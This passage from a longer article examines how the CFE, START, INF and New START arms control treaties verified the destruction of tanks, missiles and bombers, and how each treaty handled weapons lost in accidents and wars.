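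A half-destroyed tank therefore no longer counted toward the limit but still had to be reported. If a state had disabled 400 tanks and converted 150 of them, the other parties would have known that 250 hulls remained to be converted and could have asked about them. START's bomber rule used a short deadline for the same purpose. CFE's rule suited a slower process, since factories might take years to turn hundreds of tanks into cranes, but it depended on accurate reporting by the state that held the hulls.

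### Making sure that the wreck is the right one

An owner could also have tried to present a different wreck from the one it had reported. For most items this would not have mattered. If an owner reported one mobile launcher as disabled and destroyed another of the same type, it would still have lost a launcher. The swap would have helped the owner only if the substitute was worth less under the treaty's rules or was not in the count at all.

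START's rules for bombers dealt with the first possibility. A bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads for the United States and eight for the Soviet Union, while other bombers counted as one or none. A party could have gained by destroying a bomber with a low count and claiming that it was one with a high count. Inspectors therefore had the right to check the aircraft's type and category, and the owner could remove engines and other equipment beforehand only if inspectors could still identify the bomber.

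Armies keep derelict tanks for spare parts, and a state might have put a hull from one and a turret from another on a reduction site and claimed credit for a tank. To prevent this, the CFE treaty required each item to arrive as a "complete assembly", a single assembled object with all the parts that the treaty listed for destruction. The item did not have to work or even be intact. For an armoured combat vehicle, the listed parts were the hull and, if the vehicle had them, the turret and main gun.

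The rule would have excluded some genuine cases, such as a vehicle that had lost its turret in an explosion. Its owner would have had to claim it as an accident, subject to the cap on such claims. CFE had no general rule for equipment that was merely worn out. In 1996 the parties still listed the disposal of decommissioned equipment among the questions for the Joint Consultative Group to settle.

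### The tanks beyond the Urals

The longest dispute over broken weapons concerned tanks east of the Urals, outside the area that CFE covered. Between January 1989 and the signing of the treaty, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 weapons there: 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces. The move broke no agreement, but Moscow would have had to destroy most of the weapons if they had stayed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. NATO considered the move contrary to the spirit of the negotiations.

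To ease the criticism, the Soviet Union pledged in the Joint Consultative Group on 14 June 1991 to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces by the end of 1995 (*Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1991). The weapons would come from the stocks beyond the Urals, but they did not have to be the ones that had just arrived there, so Moscow could choose the oldest. It also promised to announce in advance where the work would take place and how many weapons it would involve.

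The standard of proof was "sufficient visible evidence" that the weapons had been destroyed or made militarily unusable. This was looser than the treaty's rules, which set the location of each cut. The statement did not specify who would look at the evidence or how much would be sufficient.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over the Soviet pledge, although some of the weapons were in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner 1997) reports that Russia had met only about a third of the pledge by the deadline. Russia complained repeatedly that the prescribed methods cost too much. Meanwhile, many of the tanks stood in the open and decayed, and Moscow wanted them to count toward the pledge.

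The parties settled the matter at the treaty's first review conference, in Vienna in May 1996. Russia made a new statement listing five ways a weapon could count as destroyed or unusable. The other parties welcomed the statement and annexed it to the *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996).

| Method | Evidence for the other parties |
|---|---|
| Destruction or conversion | Visible evidence that the weapon was destroyed or unusable |
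| Destruction before the 1996 statement | Satisfactory documents |
| Leaving tanks and armoured vehicles in the open, with hatches and engine covers open | Experts examined a random sample before the vehicles went for scrap |
| Weapons that were already derelict | Experts visited, by invitation, and counted them |
| Transfer to another CFE party west of the Urals | Matching notifications from Russia and the recipient |

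Under the third method, weather counted as a means of destruction. Rain and frost ruin an engine and electronics if the covers are left open long enough, but they do much less damage to armour plate or a gun barrel. Deciding whether a particular tank was beyond repair therefore took judgment. Under the statement, this fell to visiting experts, who had to cover their own costs.

Examining a sample can work well if the experts can recognise a repairable tank. If 25 of 500 tanks could still be restored, experts who examine 50 at random have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one of the 25. The chance would be much lower if only two or three were repairable, but so few tanks would hardly matter militarily. Russia also had to announce when it removed vehicles from a display site, which made it harder to show the same tanks twice.

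Counting derelict tanks was a weaker test of disarmament, because a tank that was already scrap in 1991 could count toward the 6,000 even though removing it did not reduce Russia's usable forces. Under the last method, a fully working tank counted as destroyed if Russia gave it to another party. The likely justification is that the tank would then have counted against the recipient's CFE limit.

The conference also gave Russia more time, with a new target of 2000. If Russia fell short on tanks, it could make up for as many as 2,300 of them with additional armoured combat vehicles, and the parties would treat the pledge as broadly complete. It would still have to eliminate the missing tanks later, at a date that depended on their remaining service life and "the availability of financial resources". That phrase worried the conference's chairman enough that he put an understanding on record.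 According to the *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997), the wording did not affect other arms control obligations, so no party could cite it to postpone those when money was short.

NATO governments had limited means of insisting on more. The pledge was not part of the CFE Treaty, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* noted at the time, and the tanks did not count against any limit. Russia therefore lost goodwill by delaying but none of its allowance, whereas under START a disabled missile kept counting against its owner's limit until it was destroyed. On 7 June 2003, seven and a half years after the original deadline, Russia announced that it had dealt with the last of the 6,000 tanks, and the United States and its NATO allies confirmed it.

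## How weapons were destroyed under inspection

Russia took twelve years to deal with the 6,000 tanks from beyond the Urals, under a pledge with a loose standard of proof. START and INF were much more exact, prescribing which parts of a weapon a crew had to destroy and often where to cut. Both treaties were strictest about missiles that an owner could move and hide, and START's rules for mobile missiles show the whole procedure.

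### A mobile missile's last weeks under START

The owner first had to bring the missile to one of the elimination facilities listed in the treaty's database. At least 30 days before the work began, it sent notice of the date, the place, and the number of missiles and launch canisters it would destroy. A launch canister is the sealed tube in which crews store, carry and fire a mobile missile. Before destroying a type of missile for the first time, the owner also had to send data to help inspectors recognise that type inside its canister.

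The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gave the other side both the right and the duty to send inspectors. It had to announce their names and arrival time at least 72 hours before they landed. Each side kept a list of up to 400 inspectors, and the host could reject a name only if the person had been indicted, convicted of a crime or previously expelled. The team received a schedule of the work when it arrived at the facility. If the work would start more than five days late, the inspectors had to leave the country unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

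Before inspectors arrived, the owner could remove the missile's guidance electronics and decoys. It also had to remove the reentry vehicles, the cones that protect the warheads as they reenter the atmosphere, and could do this months earlier at another site. The treaty's standing commission later agreed that the owner could take the missile out of its canister and separate the stages in advance.

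According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, an owner could liquefy the solid fuel and drain it, but could not take it out intact. Both governments had stated that they bonded the fuel to the motor case and did not use removable cartridges. With such cartridges, an owner could presumably have saved the fuel and destroyed an empty case.

The inspectors first counted the missiles and canisters and measured them to confirm their type. If a missile was still in its canister and the measurements did not confirm its type, the host had to help. It could open a maintenance hatch, cut a viewing hole or, if necessary, take the missile out. Soviet negotiators had refused to make removal compulsory, partly for safety and partly because they insisted that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile. The inspectors and their hosts then read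 the missile's unique identifier together, and destruction could begin.

The crew burned the stages or blew them up. It then had to take whatever survived of the nozzles, the motor cases and the skirts joining the stages, and crush, flatten or explode it, or cut it into two roughly equal pieces. It had to do the same to the missile's front section and the mechanism that released its warheads one at a time. The crew also had to destroy the canister. If it cut up a one-piece canister, it could cut it in half, or into three pieces with end pieces at least 1.5 metres long.

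The inspectors watched the burning or explosions from a place the host chose, through binoculars it supplied. If destroying a large batch took weeks, the other side could replace its inspectors, but no more than once every three weeks, and it had to replace at least half of them each time. A departing team leader had to stay until the crew finished the missile it was working on, and record how many missiles it had destroyed so far. The crew could not start on the next missile until the new inspectors had completed their entry procedures.

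At the end, the team leader and one of the host's escorts signed a factual report, which included the measurements. It confirmed only that the team had completed its inspection. Each government decided at home whether the owner had complied with the treaty, after its analysts had studied the report. INF's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* had required slightly more on site, where the team leader had to confirm in writing that the elimination procedures themselves were complete.

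Under START, a missile stopped counting as soon as the crew had completed the destruction procedures. Its owner reported the change within five days and did not need the other side's approval. This rule kept the inspecting side from being bound by the signature of an officer who had watched through binoculars and might have missed something. If analysts in Washington later concluded that a Soviet crew had skipped a step, the two governments would have disagreed about whether the missile still counted and would have had to settle the dispute in the standing commission.

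### What the unique identifier added

Measurements could show that an object had the right size and shape for a type of missile, but not that it was a real one. An owner might have submitted a training model of the same dimensions for destruction and kept the real missile. To guard against this, START gave inspectors the right to confirm that missiles declared to be training models really were, and they read the identifier of each mobile missile before it was destroyed.

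Before the final reading at the elimination facility, inspectors might already have read a missile's identifier several times, at different places and dates. They could read identifiers when they checked the first declarations, on routine visits to bases, and after exercises in which launchers had dispersed. The main exceptions were missiles of mobile types in silos, and missiles on launchers that had been unable to return to base and whose coordinates the host had given.

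Once the missile was destroyed, its number was no longer valid. If an inspector later found that number on a missile at a base, either the destroyed object had been a fake or someone had copied the number. A mobile missile with no number, or with one missing from the database, would also have been evidence of cheating. The owner of a hidden missile therefore could not easily have put it back among the declared ones.

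START required less when an owner destroyed a mobile launcher. Inspectors confirmed the type and number of launchers and watched the work, but the rules include nothing about identifiers. A launcher was easier to recognise by sight because it had no canister around it.

### Weapons that satellites watched

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* relied on satellites to check the destruction of silos and submarine launch tubes, so nobody from the other side had to be present. It set deadlines and display periods to give the satellites time to observe the result.

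| Item under START | What the crew had to do | Deadline after starting | How long satellites could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Remove or destroy the door, then dig the silo out to at least 8 metres or blast it to at least 6 | 180 days | During the work and for 90 days afterwards |
| Launch pad without a silo | Remove the equipment, then dig up or blast an area at least 20 metres across to a depth of 2 metres | 180 days | During the work and for 90 days afterwards |
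| Submarine launch tubes | Cut out the whole missile section, or the tubes and the hull around them | 270 days for the section, 180 for the tubes | During the work and, for the second method, at least 10 days after notice of completion |
| Shelter for a mobile launcher | Demolish the building and destroy its foundation | None | For 90 days afterwards or until an inspection |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | 60 days | During the work and for 90 days afterwards or until an inspection |

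Several of the steps served only to make satellite pictures easier to interpret. Before work on a silo began, the owner had to move all missiles, missile containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away. A satellite photo of a container next to an open silo could not have shown whether a missile was going in or coming out. The work officially began when the crew opened, removed or destroyed the silo door, which a satellite could see. Afterwards the crew could smooth the sides of the hole for safety, but could not fill it with earth until the 90 days were over.

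Silos used for training did not have to be destroyed to a minimum depth, because they usually stood close to other buildings, where a deep excavation or a large explosion would have been dangerous. The owner also did not have to clear the area around them, since START allowed them to hold only a training model.

A submarine could go back to sea after losing its missile tubes, for example to carry cruise missiles, so START required it to look different from a ballistic missile submarine in ways that satellites could detect. It also could not have vertical tubes wide enough for the owner's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile. If the crew removed the tubes one by one, it had to cut each tube in two and leave the pieces in the open near the submarine until the work was finished. The United States also obtained an assurance that Soviet shipyards would cut the hull well outside the outermost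 tubes.

The other side could send inspectors to confirm a bomber's type, then follow its destruction by satellite. The US commentary explains that the work took too long for inspectors to stay throughout. If they had come for the start of the work on a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, they could not return to confirm the end.

Relying on satellites also spared the host from escorting foreign officers while its crews dismantled a silo or submarine. A satellite image would not have been enough for a mobile missile, because it could not show which missile a burnt motor case had come from.

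### Where to cut and what to spare

The term "assembly joint", which appears throughout the elimination rules of both treaties, means a place where the manufacturer bolted or otherwise fastened two parts together. If a crew separates a launcher at a joint, another crew can reassemble it. Cutting through the solid metal next to the joint does much more damage, because someone then has to make a new part or weld the old one, and the weld may fail.

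INF required crews to cut the machinery that raised missiles for launch, and to cut the wings and tails off cruise missiles, in both cases at places that were not joints. For bombers, START required crews to sever the tail at a place "obviously not an assembly joint", but let them remove the wings anywhere and by any method. This was acceptable because crews finally had to cut the fuselage in two within the area where the wings had been attached, which ruined the part that new wings would have needed.

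The rules also repeatedly required two pieces "of approximately equal size". Without that phrase, an owner could have trimmed a few centimetres from the end of a motor case and claimed to have cut it in two.

START and INF both let owners keep some parts of the weapons they eliminated. Under START, owners had to destroy only the parts that the protocol named and could salvage the rest, including the warheads. INF let each side remove the nuclear device and the guidance elements before a missile reached the elimination facility. The treaties limited or banned missiles, launchers and bombers, and their rules focused on parts that were large, expensive and necessary for a launch. This made destruction cheaper and easier to accept, and it kept inspectors away from warhead designs. However, an owner could put a salvaged warhead on another missile.

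A START missile could arrive without its warheads and guidance, and under the later agreement in separate stages, because its measurements and identifier tied the pieces to a declared missile. CFE, by contrast, counted tanks but did not track individual ones, so it relied on its complete-assembly rule to stop states from claiming credit for loose derelict parts. The rule did not prove that a tank had been in service, but it required one hull, one turret and one gun for each credit.

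These detailed rules covered only the weapons the negotiators had in mind. START had no procedure for destroying a mobile missile with a liquid-fuel main engine, or a bomber without a tail, such as the American B-2. The parties agreed that destroying either would not count under the treaty until the standing commission had worked out a procedure.

### The SS-23 launchers

The INF Treaty let the Soviet Union keep the vehicles that had carried its missiles, in a shortened form. Crews had to remove the erector, which raised the missile for firing, and cut off its mountings. They then had to cut a section from the rear of the vehicle, behind the last axle, at least 0.78 metres long for the SS-20, 0.85 for the SS-23 and 1.10 for the SS-12. But crews had to cut the chassis of every American Pershing and cruise missile launcher in half.

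The protocol's stated aim was to make it impossible to restore the items for purposes the treaty prohibited. But it did not require crews to destroy the section they had cut from a Soviet vehicle, or forbid anyone to put the section back.

According to the US commentary, the Soviets welded sections back on to some SS-23 launchers after completing the elimination procedures. The commentary does not give a number or a motive. The vehicles had lost their erectors and mountings, so they could not have launched anything without much more work. A full-length truck is also more useful, and the Soviet Union had always wanted to use the vehicles in the civilian economy. It is arguable whether the welding broke the treaty, because the protocol prohibited restoration only for purposes inconsistent with the treaty.

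It did undo a step that inspectors had watched and confirmed in writing. The American negotiators were then still working on START, and they made sure that its rules dealt with the problem. START kept the length of 0.78 metres for road-mobile launchers but added three requirements:

- The crew had to cut the removed section into two roughly equal pieces.
- It had to cut each of the mountings in two as well, which INF had not required for these vehicles.
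- Nobody could weld, mount or otherwise attach any part to the chassis so as to make it longer.

Inspectors could check the first two on the day. The ban on lengthening the vehicle applied indefinitely, but START's launcher rules gave inspectors no right to return and measure it. The ban's value was mainly legal, because if a satellite or visitor later saw a lengthened chassis, the owner could no longer argue that the treaty allowed it. START avoided this problem for rail launchers by requiring crews to cut the railcar in half.

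### INF: 2,692 missiles in three years

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, gives the fullest account of how weapons were destroyed in practice. The US Defense Department set up the agency in January 1988 to carry out the inspections. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

| Missile | Owner | Number | How the crews destroyed them |
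|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | Launched 72 and blew up most of the others |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | Blew them up |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | Blew them up |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 155 | Cut up the fuel tanks and engine nozzles |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | Cut them lengthwise |
| Pershing IA and II | United States | 403 | Fired the motors on a stand and crushed the cases |
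| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | 443 | Cut them lengthwise |

How a missile was destroyed depended on how it was built. The SS-4 and SS-5 used liquid fuel, so crews could empty the tanks and saw them in two. Cruise missiles were small aircraft with thin bodies, and cutting one along its whole length left nothing worth repairing. The other missiles used solid fuel, which cannot be poured out, so crews burned them or blew them up.

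The INF rules were also meant to stop either side from learning anything useful from the destruction, as it could from a missile test. A stage burned on a stand could not carry instruments, and an inspector had to check this and then keep the stage in sight until it had burned out. When the Soviet Union destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them, it had to fire them one at a time, at least six hours apart. It could not collect data from them, except for signals needed for safety, or use them as targets for testing missile defences.

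The Soviet Union had the more demanding timetable. It had to destroy its 957 shorter-range missiles, the SS-12s and SS-23s, within 18 months, by 30 November 1989. It destroyed the last SS-12 on 25 July that year and the last SS-23 on 27 October. The last two SS-20s were blown up at the Kapustin Yar test site on 12 May 1991, and the last SS-20 launchers and transport vehicles were destroyed on 28 May, three days before the overall deadline. The United States had destroyed its last missile on 6 May.

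Confirming types led to some puzzles. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who led American escort teams, told Harahan in 1989 about two at an air base in Arizona. Soviet inspectors there saw some launch canisters that were 20 inches shorter than the one in the treaty's official photograph. On another visit, the training missiles did not all look alike. The inspectors discussed them for about an hour and seemed to suspect that the United States had more models of cruise missile than it had declared. The Americans explained that different trainers served different purposes. The inspectors noted the differences in their report but did not record them as an ambiguity under the treaty.

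This was how the procedure was supposed to work, although it helped that both governments wanted the treaty to succeed. A more suspicious team could have held up a whole batch over a canister of the wrong length. Boyd, an officer of the agency speaking to its historian, would also have had little reason to dwell on quarrels.

### People and money

American inspectors observed every elimination of a Soviet missile, and Soviet inspectors did the same in the United States and West Germany. Between 1988 and 1991, the American agency sent 129 teams, usually of about ten people, to Soviet elimination sites. That is roughly 14 missiles per team, though some teams only watched vehicles being cut up. Another 64 American teams escorted Soviet inspectors at eliminations on the American side. Including visits to missile bases and other sites, the agency took part in more than 600 inspections and escorts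 over the three years.

Looking at missiles was only part of this effort. Inspectors also needed visas, aircraft, interpreters, food and beds, often in remote places. Boyd estimated that three quarters of his own work was logistics. His office planned for a Soviet team to stay about ten days at an elimination, and once took over a block of officers' rooms for six weeks.

According to Harahan, early estimates put the agency's needs at up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. Three years at $120 million a year would have cost $360 million, or about $134,000 for each missile the two countries destroyed. This figure is rough because the estimates were made before the work began and covered all INF inspections, including a permanent team of up to 30 people at the gate of a Soviet missile factory. They presumably left out what the American army and air force spent on moving and destroying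 their own missiles, and they did not include Soviet costs.

Two governments with strong reasons to cooperate needed several hundred people and a large budget to watch the destruction of fewer than 3,000 missiles, each several metres long and on a declared list. Some of this cost did not depend on the number of missiles. A team that had flown to Saryozek in Kazakhstan could watch a crew blow up 20 missiles for almost the same cost as two, so collecting the weapons in a few places and destroying them in batches saved money. The two countries together used only 12 elimination sites.

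### New START's lighter steps

New START required much less, partly because of cost. Inspectors no longer had to be present while a crew burned out a solid-fuel missile's motor. They could come during the following 30 days to look at the casing, after the crew had cut it in two or made a hole in it.

An owner could therefore work at its own pace and lay out a batch of casings for a single visit. The other side's inspectors no longer spent weeks waiting for crews, and it no longer had to rotate inspectors. But they also no longer watched the missile burn, which had shown them that the motor contained fuel and that the casing left afterwards was the one they had measured before. Arriving three weeks later, they saw a casing with a hole in it and had to rely on its markings and earlier records to connect it with a particular missile.

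The loss mattered less than it would have under START because New START did not limit stored missiles, so an owner had little reason to fake a missile's destruction.

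## What happened when weapons were lost in accidents and wars

Nearly every accident that became public under these treaties involved a heavy bomber. Bombers fly often, their crashes kill people, and the press usually hears of them within hours. At least eight American and Russian bombers crashed or burned beyond repair between 2003 and 2016 while START or New START was in force.

| Date | Bomber | What happened | Treaty in force | What the public could see of the count |
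|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2003 | Tu-160 (Russia) | Crashed in the Saratov region | START | Fell from 15 to 14 |
| February 2008 | B-2 (US) | Crashed on Guam | START | Fell from 21 to 20 |
| 21 July 2008 | B-52H (US) | Crashed into the sea off Guam | START | Fell from 94 to 93 |
| April 2013 | Tu-95MS (Russia) | Burned | New START | Nothing for bombers alone |
| 28 January 2014 | B-52H (US) | Burned, beyond repair | New START | Active aircraft fell from 76 to 75 |
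| 8 June 2015 | Tu-95MS (Russia) | Caught fire during take-off | New START | Nothing for bombers alone |
| 14 July 2015 | Tu-95MS (Russia) | Crashed near Khabarovsk | New START | Nothing for bombers alone |
| 19 May 2016 | B-52H (US) | Burned on Guam | New START | Active aircraft fell from 75 to 74 |

### Bombers lost under START

START gave Russia five days to report the Tu-160 that crashed in 2003, but the public heard the same day. Defence Ministry officials said that it was the first Tu-160 to crash since the type entered service in 1987 and that Russia had 15 of them, according to Interfax's *Thursday bomber crash first in history of Russian strategic air force* (2003). Russia had also declared 15 in its START data for July 2000, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes. Four months after the crash, StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2004) counted 14 that could fly. StrategyPage is a minor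 source, and "able to fly" is not a treaty category, but the numbers are consistent with an honest report. START counted each Tu-160 as eight warheads, so the crash lowered Russia's warhead total under the treaty by eight.

The B-2 crashed on land and left a wreck, so the United States could report it either as disabled beyond repair or as an accidental loss. If it was reported as disabled beyond repair, the wreck might have kept counting under START, because the treaty had no elimination procedure for a bomber without a tail. Reporting an accidental loss would have avoided this problem. The notification is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm which rule the United States used.

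A State Department fact sheet on New START later listed 22 B-2s, although Northrop Grumman had built only 21 and one had crashed. To an outsider, the total looked like a sign of a false loss report. When Air & Space Forces Magazine asked about the discrepancy, Air Force officials replied that the sheet correctly reflected the 20 aircraft that counted under the treaty. The sheet listed 11 deployed and nine non-deployed aircraft, plus two "test" aircraft, which presumably appeared twice.

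The B-52 that crashed in July 2008 sank at sea, where an owner's claim of a loss is hardest to check, but the US Air Force announced the crash the same day. Air Combat Command's *B-52 crashes off coast of Guam* (2008) reported that the plane went down at about 9:45 a.m. off the island's northwest coast and that rescuers were looking for six crew members. All six died, as Schanz's *BUFF Blogging for Arms Control* (2008) noted the next month.

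The treaty message about the crash would have contained less information than the press had. A U.S. Air Force instruction on START reporting required units to report the coordinates where an item was lost. Units also entered the aircraft's serial number, but a central office removed it before transmission because START did not require it for bombers. Russia would have learned that a B-52H had gone down at a particular point in the Pacific, but not which aircraft it was. For a bomber reported as disabled beyond repair rather than lost, the instruction required three or four further messages, the last confirming its elimination.

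The crash also replaced a planned retirement. In 2008 the Air Force intended to retire 18 of its 94 B-52Hs, according to the Nautilus Institute's *B-52H Fleet Structure and New START Treaty-related Armament Capability Changes, 2008-2024* (2024), which tracks each aircraft by serial number. It put 13 into storage and turned four into ground trainers, and the crashed bomber was the eighteenth. The United States did not need the room freed by the crash under START's ceilings, because it had 1,198 deployed missiles and bombers on 1 January 2009, against a limit of 1,600, according to the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009).

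### Bombers lost and replaced under New START

The Air Force replaced the two B-52s that burned in 2014 and 2016 with aircraft from storage in the Arizona desert. Because it could replace them, it would have gained from falsely reporting them lost.

After the 2014 fire, mechanics took a bomber, 61-0007, out of desert storage in February 2015 and returned it to service in September 2016. The burnt aircraft stayed at its base in Louisiana until July 2017, and crews dismantled it in 2018. For ten months, the replacement was in service while the original was still at the base. Under START, the burnt bomber would have counted until crews had cut it up, but under New START the United States apparently had no deadline for dismantling it.

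The return of 61-0007 did not add a bomber to the treaty total, because stored bombers already counted. The Air Force had long since retired its older B-52Gs, but 39 of them counted until crews destroyed them to meet New START's limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Last B-52G Falls to New START*. A burnt bomber, unlike these intact ones, could leave the count as soon as its owner reported the fire.

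The replacement for the bomber that burned in 2016 took longer. Mechanics removed it from storage in May 2019 and returned it to service in March 2021. By then the Air Force had converted some of its B-52s to carry only conventional weapons, and the replacement was one of these. New START's limits covered only bombers equipped for nuclear weapons, so the replacement did not count toward them. The burnt aircraft seems to have been due for the same conversion, since the number of active bombers awaiting conversion fell from 30 to 29 after the fire. If so, it would have left the count within a year even without the fire.

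The Nautilus Institute sorts the B-52Hs for each year into active, stored, destroyed and a few smaller groups, which always add up to 102 aircraft. In 2014, 75 were active, 13 were in storage, four were ground trainers, one was the burnt aircraft in Louisiana, and nine had been destroyed earlier. If a bomber reported destroyed had gone back into service, it would have had to appear under a serial number already listed as lost. Anyone could do this accounting for American bombers because the United States published detailed figures on its own forces.

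Outsiders could not do the same for Russia's bombers, although they could learn a good deal about individual crashes. Video shows the Tu-95MS that caught fire in June 2015, and a Russian blog identified its tail number, according to Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Two Tu-95MS bombers lost in the last two months* (2015). Two crew members died in that accident and two more in a July crash, after which the Russian press reported that three or four of the aircraft's engines had failed. The Defence Ministry published the time of the July crash and its distance from Khabarovsk, 80 kilometres, and said the aircraft had carried no weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Russian Tu-95 Strategic Bomber Crashes* (2015). New START required much the same information, along with exact coordinates and the unique identifier. Less is public about the 2013 fire, though the fire has its own entry in Russian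 strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive*.

### What the notifications kept secret

Press reports are the main evidence for these cases because the treaty messages about them are confidential. In May 1994, the START parties agreed that each side could release most notifications after three months, including the six-monthly updates of the database. But according to the State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), neither side could release notices that an item had been lost in an accident or disabled beyond repair. An outsider could see that a party had one bomber fewer in July than in January, but not what it had told the other side about the reason.

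Most of the standing commission's correspondence was on the same list, including requests for a special session and the replies. If one party had raised doubts about a loss report there, those doubts would have been as secret as the report. But a request to clarify a notification could be released after three months, unless the party that had provided the information objected.

Broken missiles had a partial exception. In the commission in 2002, the United States set out how it would handle a silo or submarine missile that was disabled beyond repair. According to the Defense Department's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXIV* (2002), the missile would still be counted until it was eliminated, and every data update until then would mark it with an asterisk and a footnote giving its location. The parties could publish those updates after three months, so the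 public might have learned about a broken missile from a footnote while the original notice stayed secret.

New START reduced the data available to the public. The first published data was six numbers, three for each country, which the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* called "slim picking" compared with START. The United States had published Russia's START data but accepted a Russian demand not to do so under the new treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Russia's bomber losses in 2013 and 2015 therefore could not be identified in the published totals, which also included hundreds of missiles.

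### Tanks that changed hands

CFE's negotiators had expected crashes and fires, but not that some of the Soviet Union's successor states would go to war with one another or with separatists before the reductions were complete. A captured tank is lost to its former owner, but it still works and someone else has it. Accident rules don't fit this case, because they remove an item from the count on the assumption that it no longer exists.

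The largest problem was Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory inside Azerbaijan that Armenian forces held after the war of the early 1990s. Wallner explains that by the November 1995 deadline for reductions, nobody could estimate what each side had gained and lost in the fighting, and conditions there made on-site checks impossible. Inspectors stayed out of the war-affected areas for security reasons. Armenia's declared holdings were slightly above its limits, and Azerbaijan's were well above its own.

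The same difficulty arose wherever a government did not control its whole territory, as in Georgia and Moldova, where separatists held the strip east of the Dniester. A government could hardly report the condition of equipment it could not reach, let alone destroy it at a reduction site. Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova were also among the four states that had not carried out any inspections of their own by the end of 1995.

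The accident rule would have helped these states very little even if combat losses had qualified. The treaty allowed Azerbaijan 220 tanks, so the 1.5 percent cap would have limited its credit to three tanks. A state also could not have sent an investigation report on losses from a battlefield it no longer held.

The parties came to call such weapons "unaccounted for and uncontrolled" equipment, and acknowledged that they harmed the operation of the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 2,100 more weapons than its successor states declared for reduction, and unclaimed equipment was a significant part of the reason. If every member of one alliance had lied up to its cap on accident claims in every category, together they could have hidden fewer than 1,200 weapons. War and the break-up of a state therefore left a larger gap in the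 accounts than the negotiators had been willing to risk from dishonest accident reports.

Some of the equipment was probably never lost. Armenia received 84 tanks, 50 armoured combat vehicles and 116 artillery pieces from Russia that neither country reported, and Azerbaijan accused Armenia of keeping undeclared weapons in Karabakh. A country could keep weapons out of the treaty's count by leaving them with an armed force that was not a party to the treaty and so did not have to declare them.

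Armenia promised in 1997 to help solve the problem of unaccounted-for equipment, in a declaration recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database, but the problem was still unsolved thirteen years later. In its compliance report for 2010, the US State Department (2011) attributed most of Armenia's compliance issues, and much of the unaccounted-for equipment, to the Karabakh conflict. It noted that Armenia had not changed any of its positions, and it discussed the matter alongside efforts to settle the conflict. Discussing them together was reasonable, because only a political settlement could have opened Karabakh to inspectors.

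In May 2019 Armenia reported scrapping 21 armoured vehicles that it held above its treaty limit. By 2020 its declared numbers were mostly within its limits, but they still left out the weapons of the Karabakh army, according to USC Dornsife (2020). That army survived until Azerbaijan retook Karabakh in September 2023.

### The bombers hit in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with drones launched from inside Russia. Ukraine initially claimed to have attacked 41 targets. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* listed the likely losses as seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport aircraft. US officials estimated that about ten aircraft were destroyed. Of these three types, New START covered only the Tu-95MS.

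If Russia had still been carrying out New START, it would have had to report the loss of the seven Tu-95MS bombers within five days. The treaty's rule could probably have covered these losses even though they were not accidents, because a burnt bomber is inoperable regardless of the cause. Damaged bombers would have been harder to handle, since Russia would have decided for itself which were worth repairing.

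But Russia had suspended the treaty more than two years earlier and no longer sent notifications. The State Department (2025) had complained that this deprived the United States of a main way of learning about eliminated and converted Russian weapons, and had declined to certify that Russia was complying. Russia's last declared figures, for 1 September 2022, were 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 759 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,549 warheads. Subtracting seven bombers from these would not give the current total, because the force had changed in other ways Russia did not report. Good estimates have become very difficult since the suspension, according to *Russian strategic nuclear forces* (2026).

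In wartime the owner's incentives also reverse. The accident rules had to guard against owners inventing losses, but after the drone attack Russia had a motive to play down the damage, while the attacker had a motive to exaggerate it. Outsiders could still estimate the damage within a fairly narrow range because the bombers had been standing in the open and satellites photographed the bases. Satellite photos can show that an aircraft has burned, but they are much less useful for judging whether a lightly damaged one will fly again.

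The United States kept to New START's limits until the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that considers Russia's suspension illegal. In the American view, therefore, Russia still owed a report on the seven bombers when the treaty ended.

### Whether any loss report was false

No party to START, New START, INF or CFE is publicly known to have proved that another party's accident report was false, or to have formally accused another party of inventing a loss. The closest cases under CFE were the disputes over equipment in the Caucasus, but those concerned weapons that states had failed to declare, not accidents they had claimed.

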